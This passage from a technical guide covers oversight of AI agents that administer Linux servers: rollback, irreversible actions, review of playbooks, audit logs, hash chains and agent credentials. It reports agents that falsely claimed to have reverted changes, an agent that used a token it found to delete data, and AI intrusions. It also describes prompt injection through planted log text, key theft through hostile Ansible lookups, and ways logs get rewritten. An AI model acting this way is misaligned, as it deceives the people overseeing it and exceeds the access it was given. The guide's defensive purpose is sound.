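Zhuang and colleagues tested the software with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, such as repairing a program library and then producing several files with it. The agent solved 62.2% of the tasks without the software and 87.8% with it. When they restored only the conversation and left the files changed, success fell to 43.9%, which is worse than with no rewinding. When they restored only the files, it was 65.9%. So a mediator that returns a clone to a snapshot should also remove the discarded commands and their results from what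 the model reads, and leave a short note about the failure.

In another test, the agent continued from 50 runs in which it had failed repeatedly. It completed 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without. Because most of these runs still failed with rewinding, an owner should still limit the number of attempts and then call a person.

One task with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shows why undoing damage is better than repairing it. The agent had to keep six deliberately damaged files unchanged, but it started a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. In the run without rewinding, it later made new damaged files that behaved as expected but had different contents from the originals. A similar repair on a server might replace a lost configuration file with one that works today but lacks an exception somebody added years ago.

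Zhuang and colleagues assembled the 82 tasks themselves. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an independent benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each submission, the agent also learned from the tests which requirement it had missed, and a server administrator rarely gets such clear feedback.

The evidence for STRATUS, AgentRewind and GuardedAct all comes from test systems, as is usual in this field. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, classified studies of reliability and scalability in cloud systems with help from a language model that read their abstracts. Among 1,003 studies with a clear setting, 15.8% used production data or a production deployment. The paper lists dependable operation by agents among the main gaps.

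### Actions that nobody can undo

An action is reversible only if its effects stay where the owner has a copy of the earlier state. *L3M* (2026) describes agent software that can go back to an earlier point, which restores the files the agent changed but can't take back a web request already sent. AgentRewind has the same limit and restores only the files in the agent's working directory.

Even a full snapshot is less useful in production than in a clone. If an administrator returns app-2 to its state at 10:00 after a bad change, every order and upload that arrived on its disk since then disappears too. On a live server it is usually better to restore only the files that the playbook changed. Common repairs therefore need different preparations:

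| Action | Can someone undo it? | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a configuration file | Yes | Save the old file |
| Restart a service | No, the interrupted requests are lost | Test the configuration first and choose a quiet hour |
| Upgrade a package | Usually, unless the new version converts its data | Keep the old package and back up the data |
| Delete old logs | Only from a backup | Copy the logs to another machine first |
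| Remove a database column | Only from a backup, which lacks later entries | Rename the column and remove it weeks later |
| Send mail or charge a customer | No | Use a stub in the clone, and get separate approval |
| Send data outside the company | No | Block the connection |

Owners can make some of these actions reversible. STRATUS blocks an action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On web-3, the backup volume has to be on a different disk, because moving the logs to another folder on the full disk frees no space.

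This approach is easier in Kubernetes than on an ordinary Linux server. Kubernetes records the intended state of each component, so STRATUS can save that record and restore it later. A hand-configured server has no such record, so the mediator can undo only what it copied beforehand. Chen and colleagues admit that perfect undo remains difficult even in the cloud, especially for an application's data and its interactions with outside systems.

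The mediator can sort a playbook's tasks accordingly. It might let one administrator approve a change to files that it has saved, but require a second approval and a fresh backup before any task that deletes data. If a playbook contains both kinds of task, the agent should split it so that the server can run with the corrected rule for a few days before anyone deletes data.

### Reading a playbook from an agent that may have been misled

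A successful test says little about the agent's intentions or about whether someone deceived it. In the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues, outsiders planted false explanations in logs, and the agents proposed harmful repairs that looked routine. Such a repair can pass every test described so far. Consider this task:

```yaml
    - name: Return to the stable nginx version
      ansible.builtin.dnf:
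        name: nginx-1.20.0
        allow_downgrade: true
```

This task brings back a security flaw that nginx's developers fixed in version 1.20.1. The website would still load in the clone, a second run would change nothing, and web-3 would show no drift. A reviewer who reads only the task's name would think it was a sensible repair.

The reviewer should first check the diagnosis without using the agent's explanation. If the agent blames a full disk, the reviewer can run `df -h` on web-3 to check. Visitors can fill a disk with uploads or log entries, but they can't insert their own text into the command's output. If the only evidence for a faulty nginx version is a sentence in the access log, a stranger may have written it. The reviewer can then check whether the diagnosis requires each task. For example, fixing a full disk doesn't require a different nginx version.

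Some lines in a playbook deserve a closer look wherever they appear:

| Line or task | Risk |
|---|---|
| `hosts: all`, when the fault was on one server | One mistake reaches every server |
| A new package source, `allow_downgrade` or `disable_gpg_check` | Installs an attacker's software or restores a known flaw |
| Changes to the firewall, SELinux, sudo rules or SSH keys | Opens the server to others |
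| `state: absent` with a variable in the path | If the variable is empty, the task may delete the parent directory |
| `ignore_errors: true` | The playbook continues after a failed step |
| `no_log: true` | Ansible leaves the task's details out of its output |
| `delegate_to: localhost` or `lookup('pipe', ...)` | Runs a command on the control node |

A simple program can find and highlight these lines more reliably than a tired reader. A legitimate playbook may contain several of them, such as `no_log`, which keeps passwords out of logs. The reviewer needs a reason for each one and can ask the agent to remove any that the repair doesn't need.

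The fresh clone can provide evidence about security too, if the mediator records a few facts before and after the playbook runs:

```
ss -tlnp
getenforce
dnf updateinfo list --security
```

These commands list the programs that accept network connections, show whether SELinux is enforcing its rules, and list the security updates the server is missing. On RHEL, a new entry in the last list can mean that the playbook restored a vulnerable version. Other package sources may not publish this information, in which case a person has to look up the version. The disk comparison already shows new accounts, keys and scheduled jobs, but somebody has to read those entries.

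Ansible evaluates lookups on the control node, even in check mode. A playbook with a hostile `lookup('pipe', ...)` could therefore copy the control node's keys during a trial the administrator believes is harmless. The reviewer should read the playbook before anyone runs it in any mode. The mediator can also run the tests from a disposable machine whose only credential is a key for the clone.

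## What should the audit log record, and when can it be trusted?

An audit log should link each change on a server to the person who asked for it, the agent that made it and the approval for it. No single component records all of this. The mediator's log contains the agent's request, but only the server's kernel can record which programs then ran and which files they changed. Anyone who can edit a log can remove evidence from it, so the owner needs a copy that neither the agent nor the control node can change.

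### One script in three records

Suppose an agent submits this script to clear old logs on web-3. An administrator approves it, and the mediator runs it as root through sudo:

```
source /etc/logclean.conf
find "$LOG_DIR" -name '*.gz' -mtime +30 -delete
systemctl reload nginx
```

The first line loads a settings file, which should set `LOG_DIR` to `/var/log/nginx`. Somebody changed the value to `/var/log` years ago, so the script also deletes the old compressed logs of every other service on the machine. The script prints nothing and ends without an error.

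| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator's log | The script, its description, the host, exit code 0 | The value of `LOG_DIR`, the deleted files |
| Recording of the terminal | No output, because the script printed none | Everything the script did |
| Kernel audit of program starts | `find /var/log -name *.gz -mtime +30 -delete` | The deleted files, the request |
| Kernel audit of changes in `/var/log` | The name of each deleted file | The files' contents, the request |

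The first two records look normal. The kernel's records show what the script deleted, but only the mediator's log shows that the administrator had approved a script for clearing nginx's logs.

Red Hat's MCP server is an example of the first layer. According to RHEL Lightspeed's *Audit*, which documents the logging code, the server records every tool call with its parameters, and every remote command with its host and exit code. It does not record the output, so an investigator can't tell from this log whether a line that an outsider planted on web-3 reached the model.

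Guarded command execution makes the log harder to follow. In RHEL Lightspeed's *Script Execution*, the agent sends the script's text to `validate_script`, which returns a token. If the script is read-only, the agent then sends only that token to `run_script`. The log doesn't include what tools return, and an early README, copied in Glama's *Linux MCP Server*, lists tokens among the data that the software redacts. The entry for the run may therefore have no link to the script. The entry for the remote command may still contain the script's text. An owner can check this by validating two scripts, running one, and trying to tell from the log which one ran.

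RHEL records terminal sessions with tlog, which Red Hat's *Configuring session recording by using the CLI* describes as a login shell that captures everything passing between the user's terminal and the real shell. The recordings go to the system journal, which root can delete. Red Hat notes that the journal keeps them in memory by default, so they disappear on reboot. Red Hat's term "unchangeable record" is therefore too strong. A mediator also often sends a single command over SSH without opening a terminal, so an owner should test whether tlog captures the agent's commands. When it does, the recording includes the output that the mediator's log leaves out.

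The third layer is Linux Audit, a kernel feature that records events matching the administrator's rules. According to Red Hat, these can include file access, system calls and program starts. Standard rule sets may leave out most of an agent's work. One rule in DISA's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), a baseline from the US military's IT agency, records a program start only when an ordinary user's program gains root privileges. On web-3, it would record the start of `sudo` but not `find`, because `sudo` had already switched to root before `find` began.

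An owner can add rules for the agent's account, here user number 1001:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -F auid=1001 -k agent-run
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/var/log -F perm=wa -F auid=1001 -k agent-files
```

The first rule records every program start in that account's sessions. The second records every change under `/var/log`, which the first can miss because a program can delete files without starting another program. Each rule needs a copy with `arch=b32` to cover 32-bit programs. The command `ausearch -k agent-files` lists the matching records.

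The `auid` field holds the account that originally logged in, and it stays the same when a process switches to root. Tenable's *DISA STIG Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 v1r1* explains that background services have no such account. Red Hat's mediator can run scripts through systemd-run, which may hand them to the service manager to start, and both rules would then miss them. To check, the owner can have the mediator run `cat /proc/self/loginuid`. If the output is 4294967295, the account is unset, and the owner has to drop or replace the `auid` condition in the rules. Broader rules produce more records, and Red Hat's *Auditing the system* warns that heavy auditing can slow a server down.

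### Why the agent's report is not a log

An agent usually ends its work with a summary. The summary may be accurate, but it was written by the agent the owner wants to check, and agents have falsely reported reverting changes. The program that runs the agent also saves a transcript of the session. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all three coding agents accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a message from the user when they resumed the session. A transcript that the agent's tools can edit therefore doesn't prove what the user asked for.

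The same experiments showed that the agents accepted whatever time a tool returned, and that stopping a background task could leave its process running even though the agent's software reported that the task had stopped. The mediator should therefore write each record itself, using its own clock, and the owner should confirm important results on the server, for example by listing the processes. The agent's explanation is still worth keeping because it shows what the agent was apparently trying to do, but it should be labeled separately from what the mediator measured.

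### Whose name appears in the log

Red Hat says that its MCP server works through SSH "by using your account", although the setup steps create a separate account called `mcp`. If an administrator named Anna enters her own user name instead, the server's login log and the kernel's `auid` field will attribute the agent's actions to her. If the agent then deletes the mail server's logs, the records on the server will show that Anna deleted them. She couldn't easily prove otherwise, and she could also blame the agent for something she did herself.

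A separate account for agents fixes half of the problem. If five administrators' agents share `mcp`, the log shows that an agent acted, but not for whom. SSH certificates, which deer.sh uses for its clones, can add the missing information on live servers:

```
ssh-keygen -s agent_ca -I anna/web-diagnosis/task-417 \
  -n mcp -z 417 -V +30m agent_key.pub
```

The owner's certificate authority key, `agent_ca`, signs a certificate for the account `mcp` that lasts 30 minutes. The certificate's identity field names the person (here, Anna), the agent and the task. When the agent logs in, the SSH server logs that field and the certificate's serial number, 417. The short lifetime limits how long a thief could use the certificate to add logins to the log in the agent's name. The signing program has to verify Anna through the company's normal login first, because it will put whatever name it accepts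 in the certificate.

Connection reuse can undo this. Red Hat's mediator keeps SSH connections open and reuses them, and it records the reuse only at its most detailed logging level. If task 418 uses the connection that task 417 opened, the server's log attributes both tasks to task 417. A mediator that issues a certificate for each task should also open a new connection for each. The kernel gives every login a session number, so an investigator can then trace a certificate to every program that ran in that session.

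### What one record should contain

DISA's baseline gives examples of what a record may need: times, source and destination addresses, user and process IDs, a description of the event, its success or failure, the files involved and the access rules that applied. It links the list to NIST's control AU-3. The list predates agents and does not include the request, the approval or the exact text the approver read.

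*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a November paper by two Google engineers, adds several log fields for agents, including a count of how often each approval has led to an action. It cites a study in which agents that retried a step or resumed after a crash acted on one approval several times. Single-use tokens did not prevent this, because each retry received a new token. The second run may matter more than the first when a playbook deletes data or charges customers.

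A mediator's record for web-3 could combine these fields:

```json
{
  "number": 4711,
  "time": "2026-11-12T03:14:07Z",
  "person": "anna",
  "agent": "web-diagnosis",
  "task": 417,
  "request": "web-3 has stopped serving pages. Find out why and fix it.",
  "host": "web-3",
  "script_sha256": "9f2c...",
  "approved_by": "ben",
  "approval_uses": 1,
  "exit_code": 0,
  "previous_hash": "51d0..."
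}
```

The field `script_sha256` holds a hash of the script, whose text is stored separately. If it matches the hash of the text Ben approved, the mediator ran what he had read. The last field makes later changes to the log detectable.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint. A hash chain computes the fingerprint of each record together with the previous fingerprint:

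h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Four records are enough to see the effect. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, let H be a toy function: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number of files that the action changed, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts with h(0) = 1. Afterwards somebody alters the second record so that it shows 12 deleted files instead of 412:

| i | Record | Files changed | Original h(i) | h(i) after the alteration |
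|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the error log | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Deleted old logs | 412, altered to 12 | 461 | 61 |
| 3 | Edited the log rule | 1 | 228 | 428 |
| 4 | Reloaded nginx | 0 | 596 | 996 |

Every hash from the second onwards is different. If the forger leaves the stored hashes alone, a program that recomputes them finds the mismatch at record 2. If the forger replaces only h(2), the mismatch moves to record 3. The toy function would miss a change from 412 to 1,412 because both numbers end in the same three digits, so real logs use a function like SHA-256.

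A forger who can write to the whole log can replace all the later hashes. The new chain, which ends in 996, is consistent, so the checking program finds nothing wrong. The forgery can be detected only with a copy of the original last hash, 596, stored where the forger can't change it. The saved hash also reveals whether records were deleted from the end, because the first three records alone form a valid chain, but one that ends in 228. An owner therefore has to keep the latest hash where neither the agent nor the control node can overwrite it.

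A saved hash shows that somebody changed the log, but it can't restore the original text. It also doesn't cover records written after the last save, so if the mediator saves the hash every hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of records undetected. Sending each record to another machine immediately mostly solves both problems. Graylog's *Linux AuditD Content Pack*, the log software vendor's documentation, describes doing this for kernel audit records with rsyslog, a standard Linux logging service. An intruder may first turn off forwarding, so the receiving machine should raise an alarm when a server stops sending records or a record number is missing.

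NIST's control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen staff when they detect any of these. Its extension AU-9(2) calls for storing the records on a physically different system from the one they describe.

Hash chaining adds little delay and needs little storage. Shah and Kathrotia tested their own software on 20,000 operations and measured median times of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of operation, and an average record size of 524 bytes. At that size, an agent that runs 1,000 commands a day would fill less than 200 MB a year. Their guarantee doesn't cover a compromised program around the agent or an operator who can rewrite the store. The second case is a real possibility on-premise, since the same few people may have root on every machine. To guard against it, the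 owner can have another department run the log machine or send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day.

### Where existing tools keep their logs

Fluid's original design kept the audit log in a PostgreSQL database on the control node. This protects the log from an agent that misbehaves inside a clone, as long as the clone can't connect to the database. For actions inside a clone, the design also fits AU-9(2), because the log is on a different machine from the clone.

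The log is not protected against an intruder on the control node. The mediator's own database account can add records and may be able to change them. The owner can revoke its update and delete rights, but root on the control node can take over the database's administrator account and restore those rights. An intruder could then rewrite the records of the control node's most dangerous actions, such as using its key to the hypervisor hosts and applying playbooks. A hash chain in the same database wouldn't help, because the intruder would recompute it.

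PostgreSQL can continuously copy a table to a second machine. An ordinary copy repeats deletions too, so the owner has to restrict it to new rows. If the table is called `audit_log`:

```
CREATE PUBLICATION audit_copy FOR TABLE audit_log WITH (publish = 'insert');
```

The second machine then connects to the control node and fetches each new row. The control node doesn't need to store a password for the second machine, so an intruder on the control node can add false records from then on but can't remove the ones already copied.

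Red Hat's mediator log has less protection by default. According to RHEL Lightspeed's *Debug Logging and Diagnostics*, the mediator writes it to the home directory of the user who runs the mediator, normally the same user who runs the agent. An agent with a shell or file-editing tool on that machine could probably change the log. The owner can choose another directory, but the mediator still writes there with that user's rights.

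A log can also be deleted before anyone needs it. Glama's copy of the README gives a default retention period of ten days. *An AI-operated infrastructure control node*, a systems engineer's description of a server that Claude runs, says the log keeps each call's tool, parameters, time and network address for 90 days. The agent can run commands and write files on that server, and the description mentions no copy elsewhere. Anthropic discovered its models' April intrusions only in late July, so even 90 days might have been too short. The records take up so little space that an owner can keep them for years.

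### Secrets that end up in the log

A detailed log collects passwords and customer data from every server it covers. Red Hat's mediator redacts by the name of the parameter, so it hides the value of one called `password`. It leaves this command alone, because the parameter's name is `script`:

```
mysql -u shop -pHunter2 -e 'SHOW PROCESSLIST'
```

The kernel's record of the program start includes the same arguments. Terminal recordings contain whatever a command printed, including any configuration file the agent opened. Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL* says that tlog ignores keyboard input by default, because recording it would store every typed password in plain text.

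Storing the recordings in the system journal creates another risk. RHEL Lightspeed suggests adding the agent's account to the `systemd-journal` group, which could let the agent read recordings of the administrators' own sessions. An owner who does both should move the recordings elsewhere or give the agent access to selected logs only.

Programs can read passwords from a protected file, which keeps them off the command line and so out of two of the three records. For the rest, Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the full texts in an encrypted store with restricted access and putting only their fingerprints in the log. This also solves a conflict with privacy law. Deleting a customer's name from a chained record would break the chain, but the owner can delete a text from the separate store and leave its fingerprint in place. Someone could easily guess a short secret and check the guess against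 an ordinary fingerprint, so they suggest a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

### Letting software read the log

Nobody reads thousands of commands a day, and a single script can produce hundreds of kernel records. Red Hat recommends counting requests and errors for each tool and raising an alarm when the numbers jump. Such an alarm would reveal an agent that keeps trying after refusals, but would miss one harmful command among many ordinary ones.

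Comparing the layers with each other is more precise. Every login with an agent's certificate should match a connection in the mediator's log, and every program start in that session should belong to a command the mediator sent. A login without a match means somebody used the agent's credential without going through the mediator, as the agent at PocketOS did with the token it had found. A short program can make this comparison, and instructions written into a log won't change what it checks. A language model that reviews logs may be easier to mislead, because the logs contain outsiders' text. Li and colleagues found a related weakness in a model that checks agents' permissions, because the agent controlled part of what the model read.

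Published results for automated review are mixed. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures by groups of agents, the best of three methods found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. They also cite a 2026 study in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checked the order of events against fixed rules. The program caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. At that rate, 40 harmless repairs a day would produce about twelve false alarms.

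Shah and Kathrotia argue that logs leave out the important moments. They define a state transfer as any point at which the program around the model moves information, such as when it passes a tool's output to the model, shortens a long history, saves a note for later sessions or returns to an earlier state. Suppose that on Monday an agent reads a planted sentence in web-3's access log and saves a note that the installed nginx version is faulty. On Thursday another session reads the note and downgrades nginx on app-2. A log of tool calls would show an ordinary downgrade on Thursday, with nothing linking it to the planted sentence. If the mediator also records the source and fingerprint of each text at each transfer, an investigator can trace the note back to that sentence.

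Shortening an agent's history can remove the user's restrictions. In one cited test, summaries preserved only 17% of them on average, so an instruction such as "leave the archive alone" may vanish halfway through a long repair. Returning to an earlier state can also be incomplete. When a model server kept its memory of an abandoned attempt, that memory changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request no longer contained the discarded text. Owners who run a model on their own hardware can clear this memory after a rollback and record that they did.

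To test their records, the two engineers built the logging software and used it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of planted fault, such as a reused approval or a lost instruction.

| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
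| A standard trace of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| State transfers, with fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with a model's checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

These figures favour the new design, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the fields that expose them. The 16.7% for tool calls equals 20 of 120 runs, the size of one family, so a different mix of faults would give a different result. They also write that the method still needs testing with live models on production systems. Their tests of removing parts of their own records are more useful. Without the links between pieces of text, the software identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. An owner who can add only one thing to a tool-call log should therefore add the sources of what the agent read.

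Even a perfect log does not stop a harmful action. Red Hat says that Linux Audit "does not provide additional security" and only helps to discover violations. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a complete record of the request would not have slowed it. An alarm can automatically close the agent's session and revoke its certificate, which may protect other servers but will seldom happen in time to save the first one affected.

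Logs are also poor at showing what an agent failed to do. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which coding agents skipped duties more often than they took forbidden actions. Off-the-shelf models that reviewed the runs found at most 49% of such problems. If an agent skips a required database backup before an upgrade, the log has no entry for the omission. The mediator can enforce such a duty with a fixed rule, refusing the upgrade until its own log contains a successful backup from the last hour.
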